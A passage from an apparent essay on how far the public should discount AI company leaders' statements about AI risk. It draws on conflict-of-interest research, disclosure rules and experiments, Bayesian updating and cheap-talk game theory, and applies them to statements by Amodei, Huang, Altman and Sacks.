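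No comparable collection has come out of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. The closest example for Anthropic is a message Amodei sent to his staff in July 2025, which Wired obtained. He was publicly warning at the time that democracies must keep ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. He told staff why Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states even though he expected this to enrich dictators, and wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He described the danger much as he did in public but was franker about the compromise. A message to a whole company may leak, so he probably chose his words with outsiders in mind.

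A proper study of AI companies would need internal documents from several companies, covering the same months as the public statements and not selected by either side in a lawsuit. It would have to analyze each company separately to avoid the objection that ExxonMobil's defenders raised. Readers would sort the documents and statements by the kind, severity and probability of harm, without knowing which were private.

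The study would also need far more documents than the lawsuit has produced. Supran and Oreskes found such a wide gap, 80 percent versus 12 percent, that ten documents of each kind would usually have been enough to detect it. If 60 percent of an AI company's internal documents treated extinction as a real possibility and 40 percent of its public ones did, researchers would need about 95 documents of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

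AI researchers agree much less about extinction risk than climate scientists do about warming. Supran and Oreskes could compare ExxonMobil's public statements with an established scientific finding as well as with the company's own papers. A leader who tells the public that the risk from AI is tiny may be wrong without misleading anyone, if he tells his colleagues the same thing. A similar study of AI companies would therefore have to compare what leaders say in private with what they say in public. If the critics who suspect hype are right, leaders should describe less risk in internal documents than in speeches, and if Coxon is right, they should describe more.

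## Rules for disclosing conflicts of interest and whether they work

Outsiders rarely see what company leaders tell each other, but they can often find out who pays a speaker and what the speaker owns. A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias a person's judgment or statements, whether or not it does. Medical researchers have studied for decades how well such stakes predict people's conclusions, and medical journals wrote some of the best-known rules for disclosing them.

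### What a financial tie predicts

The most extreme figures come from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, those 29 were 94 percent of the reviews by such authors, so only two of their reviews found harm. Ten of the other 75 reviews found no harm.

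The odds of finding no harm were therefore 29 to 2 for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65 for everyone else, a ratio of about 94. After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year of publication and whether it was peer reviewed, Barnes and Bero put the ratio at 88.4, with a margin of error from 16.4 to 476.5. The margin is wide because few authors with ties found harm, but even its lower end indicates a very strong association.

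This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind, since tobacco companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Evidence on that point is rare, but *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes one case. An author working for Philip Morris first concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. After the company commented on his draft, the published review said the role of secondhand smoke was less well established. One case cannot show how often this happens.

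In 1998, Stelfox and colleagues studied a dispute over the safety of calcium-channel blockers, a type of blood pressure drug. They took 70 articles, sorted the authors by their view of the drugs' safety, and asked them about their finances. Ninety-six percent of supportive authors had ties to companies that made the drugs, compared with 60 percent of neutral authors and 37 percent of critics. However, the pattern was almost the same for ties to any drug company, at 100, 67 and 43 percent, perhaps because doctors who think well of drugs in general attract money from the whole industry. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the opinion or the payment came first.

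The link is much weaker across medicine as a whole. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined evidence from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

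Sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks of method, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so the bias must enter elsewhere. TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for open medical research, says the ways sponsors can influence a study include framing the question and reporting results selectively. Companies may also test products that are more likely to work. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship itself leads to more favorable findings, but they rate the evidence on studies' conclusions as low in quality.

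An executive's essay is more like an opinion piece than a drug trial. In *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) studied several kinds of documents that recommend treatments. Across all of them, authors with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely as other authors to recommend the product under discussion. For opinion pieces alone the figure was 2.62, but its confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55, so the true effect could be large or nonexistent. The researchers also warn that something other than money may explain the association.

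Some studies find no clear link between industry funding and positive conclusions. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 infant-formula trials. Of the 40 with industry funding, 32 reached a positive conclusion, as did 7 of the 11 with independent funding. With so few independent trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

We should expect a financial tie to predict less about what people say on AI risk than it did about what scientists said on tobacco. Tobacco companies needed scientists to give one answer, while a company that sells AI models could gain or lose from a warning about AI. Chip sellers are closer to the tobacco case because their interests are clearer.

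### Rules in other fields

The table compares four sets of rules. They differ most in who has the power to punish a breach.

| Who must disclose | What they must disclose | To whom | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in medical journals | Funding for the work; related payments, patents, shares and board positions from the past 36 months | Editors, then readers | A correction or retraction; sometimes trouble with an employer |
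| Private witnesses before the US House | Related federal grants and contracts and foreign government payments from the past 36 months; any leading role in an organization with an interest in the subject | The committee, then the public | No set penalty, though a deliberate lie can be a crime |
| Stock analysts | That a report states their own views, and whether any of their pay depends on those views | Readers of the report | Fines or a ban from the industry |
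| Authors of newspaper opinion pieces | Whatever interests the editor asks about | The editor, who decides what readers see | An editor's note, or no further articles |

Many medical journals use a standard disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, but they rarely check the answers. According to TranspariMED, Lundh and colleagues noted in their review that journals often fail to enforce the rules. Enforcement can be just as weak for guidelines on treating patients. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found that 135 of 254 Danish guideline authors had conflicts, yet only one of the 45 guidelines had a disclosure statement.

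Authors can also comply with a disclosure rule that requires too little. Brownlee, a journalist, describes how the psychiatrist Charles Nemeroff did not mention his many industry ties in a review article. He said he would have listed them if the journal had asked, and its policy did not cover reviews. The heaviest penalties tend to come from publicity. José Baselga resigned as chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer center in 2018, days after reporters revealed that he had failed to disclose company payments in dozens of articles.

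The House rule mainly covers public money and foreign governments. A professor whose laboratory runs on a grant from an AI company does not have to disclose the grant, unless the professor also helps lead or advise an organization with an interest in the hearing. A chief executive has to disclose his job, which is already known, but not how many shares he owns.

The analyst rule is the only one of the four that deals with sincerity. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it in 2003, after investigators found emails in which Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, disparaged internet companies whose shares his firm was recommending. Analysts now have to certify that their published views are their own, so an email that contradicts those views is evidence of a breach. If AI executives made a similar promise, Coxon's claim that many of them sound calmer in public than in private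 could be tested legally. But US law protects statements about public policy much more strongly than paid investment research, so such a promise would probably have to be voluntary.

### Rules that apply to AI in 2026

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required authors since 2020 to disclose their funding and any related financial interests. Readers see these disclosures in the final paper, but reviewers do not, because authors submit their papers anonymously. The rule does not cover essays, interviews or podcasts, where company leaders make most of their statements about risk.

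Altman testified before the Senate in 2023 and 2025, and Amodei did in 2023. The Senate has no chamber-wide version of the House rule. At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, and Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI later explained on its website that he had no direct stake but had a small indirect one through an investment fund. He was also a large shareholder in Reddit, which agreed in 2024 to sell OpenAI access to its users' posts. Asking only about equity in OpenAI would not reveal interests like that.

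International bodies have stricter rules. In August 2025, the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. The founding resolution does not specify a penalty for failing to disclose a conflict. The EU's AI Act is stricter still. Members of its scientific panel must publish a declaration of interests and be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, which rules out those companies' chief executives even if they disclose their interests.

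Open letters have the loosest rules, since they usually list only each signer's name and job. The 2023 letter calling for a pause listed Musk as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. It did not mention his new AI company, or that his earlier gift to safety research had gone through the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. Readers can infer from the employer's name that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* probably have a financial stake, but not how large it is.

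### Interests that the rules miss

Even a complete list of a leader's shares can give the wrong impression if he has promised to give most of them away, as Anthropic's founders have. Suppose a chief executive owns $10 billion of shares and has pledged 80 percent to charity. If the price falls by a tenth, he loses $200 million of his own money and his chosen charities lose $800 million. The pledge makes him less likely to be speaking for personal gain, but he may care a great deal about what the charities could do with the money. If some of the charities work on AI safety, they also have an interest in the company's share price, and few rules would require them to disclose it.

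Companies also own parts of their rivals. When Hassabis backed the direction of Amodei's essay, he was supporting the head of Anthropic, a competitor that Google partly owns. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI in late 2025 and agreed that November to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia also agreed to invest in Anthropic, which gave Huang a reason to want it to succeed even as he questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. This makes his criticism a little more credible, but his much larger interest in selling chips makes it less so.

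Some groups that judge AI companies depend on people who have invested in those companies. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety and gave Anthropic the highest grade in 2025. Independent reviewers set the grades, and Anthropic may well have deserved its grade, but readers should know about the connection. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also invested in Anthropic, in 2021.

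Open Philanthropy also made an unusually frank disclosure when it announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI. It said that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Rules about equity or payments would not have required it to disclose any of these relationships.

Critics of the companies have interests too. LeCun's start-up depends on the idea that language models are a dead end, and investors in open-weight start-ups lose money if a law restricts those start-ups. Authors who predict doom or a collapse of the industry sell books and speeches. A former employee who keeps shares has the opposite incentive, because he profits if the company he criticizes does well. David Sacks, who dismissed the companies' warnings, needed an ethics waiver to advise the White House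 on AI, because federal law otherwise bars officials from matters that affect their finances. The New York Times later reported that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though he disputed the article.

News organizations that report on these disputes may have deals or lawsuits with the companies involved. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, while Vox Media has a partnership with it. Vox's Future Perfect section discloses the partnership to readers. It also discloses that a foundation that helps fund the section got most of its money from an early investor in Anthropic.

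### Experiments on disclosure

People who favor disclosure expect it to make advisers more careful and listeners more skeptical. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment they published in 2005. They asked some of their 147 student participants to guess the value of six jars of coins and paid them more for accurate guesses. These listeners saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The other students acted as advisers, examining the jars closely and writing down a suggested value for each. Some advisers earned more when the listener's guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. Half of the listeners whose advisers earned more for high guesses read a note in large type disclosing that incentive.

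The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

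Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers exaggerated their own estimates by $3.32 when listeners did not know about the conflict and by $7.10 when they did. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, or that they expected listeners to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. The advice was $4 higher with disclosure, but listeners discounted it by only about $2.50 more, which was not enough to offset the increase.

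Listeners who knew about the conflict had a larger typical error because their guesses varied so much, although their average guess was the closest and almost exactly right. Most people underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes happened to push them closer to the truth. The effect on the average guess was also small enough to be chance, so the evidence about advisers is stronger than the evidence about listeners.

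One reason people discount too little is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In another experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer. The warnings had no significant effect. A chief executive's estimate that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe may anchor readers in the same way, even if they know what he owns.

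Later experiments gave mixed results. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the listeners' half of the coin experiment online, using the average advice from the original. Listeners who read the disclosure, and received the worse advice that came with it, made errors 34 percent larger. A direct replication based on house prices also reproduced the advisers' result, though disclosure made little difference to listeners' accuracy. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deception and mistrust were equally common with or without disclosure.

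Disclosure seems to work better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers knew how many dots were in a large grid and earned more if their partners guessed too high. When advisers could not avoid this conflict, those who had to disclose it gave advice that was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 for those who did not have to. A new group could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Only 33 percent of those who would have to disclose the conflict accepted it, compared with 63 percent of those who would not. Average advice was 8 dots too high in the disclosure group and 62 in the other. In a further experiment, letting advisers decide whether to disclose worked about as well as forcing them to.

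Disclosure rules may do more good among the people who advise and judge AI companies than among the people who run them. A professor can turn down a consulting fee, and a safety group can turn down a donation, so both are more like the advisers who could avoid a conflict. The founder of an AI company can't easily give up his conflict, so he is more like the advisers who had no choice.

The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure usually reduced bias among doctors and professional financial advisers because it reminded them to put clients first. It tended to increase bias among untrained people giving financial advice, a setting where they thought self-interest was normal. Company leaders have no shared professional code requiring them to put the public before their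 shareholders, though some say they put the public first.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the experiments more favorable to disclosure apply to ordinary life. In several of them, advisers knew the right answer or a narrow range around it, so bad advice was a lie and disclosure made it easier to see. In ordinary life, most conflicted advisers believe what they say, and nobody can prove them wrong. This objection is especially strong for predictions about AI, because no one knows the true chance of extinction and a leader can sincerely settle on whichever figure suits his company.

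Disclosure can also be unfair to honest people. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people. Advisers lost trust when they disclosed a conflict, even if their advice was demonstrably good. The loss could shrink if people learned that the conflict was outside the adviser's control. When the advice went against the adviser's own interest, disclosure also had a positive effect on trust, because listeners could see what the adviser was giving up.

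Results outside the laboratory are no clearer. Leslie John of Harvard Business School told Lab Manager that most peer reviewers in a study of a medical journal strongly believed they could correct for authors' conflicts of interest. Seeing the disclosures did not change their recommendations, perhaps because nobody had told them how to respond. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that prescriptions for several kinds of drugs fell after Massachusetts required companies to disclose payments to doctors. A later federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

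### A model disclosure

The following disclosure is for a fictional chief executive who has written an essay about AI risk and proposed a law. It combines the list of interests used by medical journals with the promise of sincerity from the rule for stock analysts.

> I run a company that sells AI models. I own 2 percent of it, worth about $10 billion, and have pledged 80 percent of that to charity, including groups that work on AI safety. Two of our rivals own shares in the company, and I own shares in one of our chip suppliers. We have announced plans to sell shares to the public. This year we gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for laws like the one I propose. That law would cost us about $50 million a year. It would cost our smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue and make it harder for them to catch up. The estimates of risk are my own, and I have not given different ones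 to our staff, board or investors.

Existing rules already require somebody to disclose most of these kinds of information. The sentences about the law are the most useful addition, because a reader who knows only that the author owns shares can't tell whether his proposal would raise or lower their value. They are also the hardest to write honestly. An author could understate the benefit to his company, but rivals would have good reason to correct him in public.

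The table shows what a disclosure like this would put beside four real statements.

| Statement | The speaker's obvious interest | What the disclosure would add |
|---|---|---|
| Musk signs the call for a pause, March 2023 | Heads three technology companies | His newly registered AI company; his past gift through the institute that published the letter |
| Amodei calls for a slower pace, September 2026 | Heads Anthropic, which was about to sell shares | His stake and his pledge; Anthropic's $20 million political donation; how a shared limit would affect the company in the lead |
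| Huang dismisses the danger on CBS, September 2026 | Heads Nvidia, which sells chips | Nvidia's investment in Anthropic; the software for controlling AI agents that Nvidia released that month |
| Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex", September 2026 | Venture capitalist and presidential adviser | The AI companies in which he or his firm still had stakes |

The addition matters most in Musk's case, because readers of the letter had no practical way to find out about his company. Much of what the table adds for Amodei and Huang was already public, but readers of the essay or viewers of the interview would have had to look for it in several places. The coin experiment suggests that even with this information, people might have discounted the statements too little. The promise about private estimates would be difficult to check until a lawsuit or a leak produced the documents.

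Disclosures might work better if someone other than the person with the conflict published them. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly to avoid letting the adviser down. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) found that a related worry, that rejecting advice would look like an accusation, was weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source. Strangers reading an essay probably feel little of this pressure, but lawmakers and journalists who deal with a chief executive regularly might. A public register, kept by a university or a standards body, would also cover podcasts and open letters.

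Robertson found that disclosure helped listeners who could also consult an unbiased adviser, though people were poor judges of when they needed one. For AI, that adviser could be an outside evaluator with access to a company's models, as Amodei proposed in September 2026. But if companies choose and pay their own evaluators, as they could under the draft bill Anthropic circulated, the evaluators will also have a conflict of interest to disclose.

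## How far to discount what a company leader says

In the coin experiment, listeners who knew about an adviser's conflict of interest still discounted his advice too little. People can know that a speaker has a stake without knowing how much less to believe him. They can use probability theory to work this out, though the answer depends on guesses about how the speaker would behave.

### Bayes' rule

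Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change a belief. It is simplest when written with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A statement's likelihood ratio is how many times as likely a leader is to make the statement if the claim is true as if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger from AI is real. This starting estimate, called the prior, equals odds of 0.25 (0.2 divided by 0.8). A speaker with no stake in the matter would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't, so his warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. The warning multiplies the listener's odds by 4, which raises them to 1, or a probability of 50 percent. The table shows the same calculation for speakers with other incentives, and for reassurance as well as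 warnings.

| Statement and speaker | Probability of the statement if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| Warning, speaker profits from warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% |
| Warning, speaker loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 67% |
| Reassurance, no stake | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 6% |
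| Reassurance, speaker profits from reassuring | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Reassurance, speaker loses by reassuring | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 3% |

The speaker who profits from warning is as likely to warn of a real danger as the speaker with no stake, but his warning counts for less because he would often give it even if there were no danger. The speaker who loses by warning keeps quiet about a real danger more than half the time, but his warning is the most convincing because he would almost never give it without cause. This is why people tend to believe a statement against interest, meaning one that goes against the speaker's own interests.

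Discounting a leader's statement should move a listener's estimate back towards the prior, but not past it. If a leader would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20 percent. Someone who decides that Amodei's warnings are good for Anthropic has a reason to ignore them, but no evidence that AI is safer than they thought. Similarly, Huang's interest in selling chips is a reason to ignore his reassurance, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

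*The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes exceptions, in which a rational voter thinks better of a candidate after hearing something bad about him. A warning about AI would have such a reverse effect only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger was not real. The people who suspected OpenAI of using safety as an excuse for a failed training run had something like this in mind. If companies announced safety pauses mainly when their models disappointed them, a pause would be evidence that the models were weak.

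Silence should also change a listener's estimate. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* argues that seeing an advertisement for a car should raise your opinion of it only if not seeing one would have lowered it. If the speaker with no stake says nothing, the listener's estimate should fall from 20 to 6 percent. Someone who became more worried when Altman warned of "lights out for all of us" in 2023 should therefore have become less worried in late 2024, when he mentioned only lost jobs. The change should have been small, because Altman was then raising money and had another reason not to mention extinction.

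### What game theory adds

The table works only if we know how often each speaker would warn. Game theorists try to infer this from what the speaker wants, which they assume his listeners also know. They call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. Most predictions about AI fit this description.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel showed that a biased expert can still convey some information through claims that can't be checked, but only about which broad range the truth falls in. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple case. Suppose the severity of a danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only a company leader knows the number. The public wants its response to match the danger exactly, while the leader wants a response that is 0.1 higher. If the public took the leader's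 figures literally, the leader would add 0.1 to each, and the public would soon stop believing them.

A leader can still credibly say "low" or "high". The public responds to each word with the midpoint of the range it covers, so the words are credible only if a leader at the boundary between the ranges has no preference between the two responses. For a bias of *b*, that boundary is at 1/2 − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, it is 0.3, so "low" produces a response of 0.15 and "high" a response of 0.65. A leader who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he gains nothing by exaggerating.

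The leader can convey more when his bias is smaller. If *b* is 0.02, he can credibly distinguish five levels of danger, whose ranges are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36 wide, from mildest to most severe. Once the bias reaches 0.25, nothing he says conveys any information.

In this model, a figure such as Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is much less precise than it looks, and a listener may learn only that he is worried. The model also predicts that a leader who wants people to worry more is most informative when he calls a danger low, because his "low" covers a narrower range of risk than his "high". For a leader who wants people to worry less, "high" is more informative. However, the public in the model knows exactly how biased the leader is and in which direction. Listeners to AI leaders don't, since people still argue about whether a warning helps or hurts the company that gives it.

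Verifiable facts work differently. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyzes a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot lie about them. If buyers can tell when he is hiding something, they will assume the worst, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

Suppose every AI developer has run the same safety test, scored from 1 to 10, and everyone knows this. A company that scored 10 will publish its result. Listeners then know that the silent companies scored 9 or less, so a company that scored 9 will also publish, to avoid being mistaken for an average silent company. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until only the company with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing.

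Listeners can infer bad news from a company's silence only if they know that the company has a result. If a developer usually publishes the results of a certain test but leaves them out for its newest model, the result was probably bad. We can infer very little from the silence of C. C. Wei, who runs the chipmaker TSMC, because nobody knows whether he has any evidence about the risk from AI.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to examine only some of the facts. The salesman then presents the most favorable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those he has seen. Most readers of a long safety report are in this position.

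*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as opposite ends of a continuum. A prospectus is closer to verifiable disclosure than an essay or a podcast is, because investors can sue over false statements in it.

Biased advisers can sometimes be more useful than neutral ones, because an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a decision maker to a problem in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Calvert made this argument about political advice in 1985, and *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied it to foreign policy.

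Suppose an alarmist adviser warns with probability 0.95 if a danger is real and 0.7 if it isn't. His warning raises a 20 percent estimate only to 25 percent. But if he says there is no danger, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.3, or one sixth, and the estimate falls to 4 percent. The same reassurance from an adviser with no stake would lower it only to 6 percent. A lawmaker who would drop a safety bill only if her estimate fell below 5 percent should therefore consult the alarmist, because nothing the other adviser says could change her decision.

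Amodei's criticism of "doomerism" in January 2026 should have counted for more than the same criticism from Huang only if alarm about AI is good for Anthropic. If alarm drives Anthropic's customers away, Amodei had a commercial reason to reassure them.

### How investors, voters and doctors discount

Stock analysts, like AI company leaders, know more than most of their listeners and have reasons to distort what they say. They rate shares on a scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell", and favorable ratings bring in more trading. Some also work for banks that are helping the rated company sell its shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that only 4.5 percent of ratings were negative.

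*Are small investors naive about incentives?* (2007) examines trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, treating large trades as the work of institutions and small ones as the work of individuals. The table shows how each group reacted, according to the published version of the paper.

| Analyst's rating | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
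| Buy | Did nothing unusual | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | Did nothing unusual |

Large investors treated each rating as roughly one step worse than it sounded, and discounted it further if the analyst's firm was helping to sell the shares. Small investors took ratings at face value, whether or not the analyst had this conflict of interest. Finding out about an analyst's ties takes effort, but so few ratings were negative that small investors could have treated a "hold" as a reason to sell without researching the analyst. Those who took the ratings at face value lost money. Ratings from analysts with conflicts were more distorted for shares that more analysts covered, so competition did not help.

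The large investors did not ignore the analysts. The ratings were too high, but their order was still informative, so a "strong buy" was a better sign than a "buy". We can read AI leaders similarly, by giving less weight to how alarmed they sound and more to whether they sound more alarmed than last year.

In another paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar distinguish strategic distortion from genuine overoptimism. Analysts usually choose which shares to cover and tend to choose ones they like, so their ratings would be too high even if every analyst were sincere. Milgrom describes a similar effect in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the object was worth. The same effect may shape who leads AI companies. People who overestimate how powerful AI will become are more likely to start a company to build it, and people who underestimate its dangers are more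 likely to be comfortable selling chips to everyone. So even what sincere leaders say needs some discount.

Voters seem to discount biased sources better than small investors do. Knight and Chiang (*Media Bias and Influence*, 2008) used surveys of 32,014 people to study newspaper endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They used each newspaper's owner and its readers' politics to estimate how likely it was to endorse the Democrat, then compared readers' voting intentions before and after the endorsement.

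Knight and Chiang estimate that The New York Times had a 90 percent chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000, and that its endorsement persuaded less than 1 percent of its readers to switch. The Denver Post had only a 35 percent chance of endorsing Gore, and when it did, it persuaded about 3 percent. The Chicago Sun-Times had a 58 percent chance of endorsing Gore but chose George W. Bush, with about the same effect as the Denver Post's endorsement. When Knight and Chiang treated all endorsements as equally credible, they could not detect any effect. We would expect this pattern from Calvert's argument, although it was weaker in some of their checks.

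Readers could learn a newspaper's politics from decades of endorsements. The public has had much less time to learn about AI companies, whose interests also change faster.

The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 study in which Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or nobody as the funder. The doctors, whose medical training covers how to judge evidence, recognized the more rigorous trials. But among equally rigorous trials, they found those funded by a drug company less credible and were less willing to act on them.

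This may have been rational, because a company can withhold data or leave a bad result unpublished, and a reader of the summary cannot tell. Nobody knows how large the discount should be, and later experiments did not find the same effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosing this information had a large effect on family doctors' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial as equally credible whether or not they knew a company had paid for it, although psychiatrists are often critical of the drug industry. So even trained readers who distrust an industry do not reliably discount its claims.

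### Trust in AI companies

Most Americans distrust AI companies. In a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Only 8 percent had a great deal or quite a bit. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI had declined in 2026, and Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that 31 percent of Gallup's respondents did not trust businesses with AI at all. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, according to Tokenfeed.

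The public has no more trust in other institutions. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* gives AI companies a net score of −14 for using AI responsibly, compared with −18 for large technology companies and −22 for news organizations. Respondents to Pew's survey had even less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

These surveys measure whether people trust companies to behave well, which is different from whether they believe what company leaders say. A person who thinks OpenAI is reckless might take its warnings more seriously for that reason. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. That would be odd if trusting a company meant believing its leader's warnings, since several leaders were calling for regulation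 that year. For many respondents, trust probably meant confidence that the companies would handle the danger themselves.

Politics affects these opinions too. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026, according to Axios (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported a gap of only 1 point for Anthropic. OpenAI's commercial interests are the same whoever is listening, so people who judged it only by those interests would have no reason to divide by party.

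None of these surveys changes the speaker while keeping the words the same, so they can't measure how much people discount a warning because of who gives it. An experiment could show everyone the same sentence about extinction and attribute it to the head of a company that sells models, the head of a chip company, a professor with no ties to either, or nobody. If about half of one group believed the warning, researchers would need around 1,600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their headline experiments. A second set of groups should read a reassuring sentence, because people may discount only the speakers they already disagree with.

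### Three statements

To judge a real statement, we need to estimate how likely the leader or company was to make it if the claim is true and if it is false. Those probabilities depend on whether the statement helps or hurts the company, which people often disagree about, so the table gives a result for each assumption. The numbers in brackets are the two probabilities, with the one for a true claim first. They are rough guesses, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

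| Statement | Claim to judge | Prior | If the statement helps the company | If it hurts the company | If both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei calls for a slower pace, September 2026 | AI agents will soon cause a disaster unless developers slow down | 20% | 25% (0.8, 0.6) | 50% (0.4, 0.1) | 30% |
| Huang calls the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", July 2026 | AI poses a serious risk of ending humanity | 20% | 19% (0.9, 0.95) | 8% (0.2, 0.6) | 15% |
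| OpenAI opposes SB 1047, August 2024 | The bill would do more harm than good | 50% | 56% (0.9, 0.7) | 80% (0.6, 0.15) | 64% |

Amodei's call might have helped Anthropic by making it look careful before it listed its shares and by protecting its lead. If so, he would probably have made it whether or not disaster was near. If the call was more likely to frighten customers and anger the president, he needed a better reason to make it, and the estimate rises to 50 percent. It stays below the 67 percent of the earlier example because Amodei has worried about AI since at least 2013, and someone that worried might raise the alarm too soon even if doing so somewhat hurt his company. Listeners who already knew about the attack on Hugging Face should have included it in their prior, to avoid counting it again when he cited it.

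Huang has dismissed the danger since 2023, and the attack on Hugging Face did not change his mind. He would probably have called it nonsense in almost any circumstances, so his statement barely changes the estimate of the danger. Hong points out that defending against rogue AI also takes chips. If alarm is therefore good for Nvidia, Huang's reassurance goes against the company's interests. But this is less plausible than alarm being bad for Nvidia, because the company would probably lose much more from a slowdown than it could gain from selling chips for defense.

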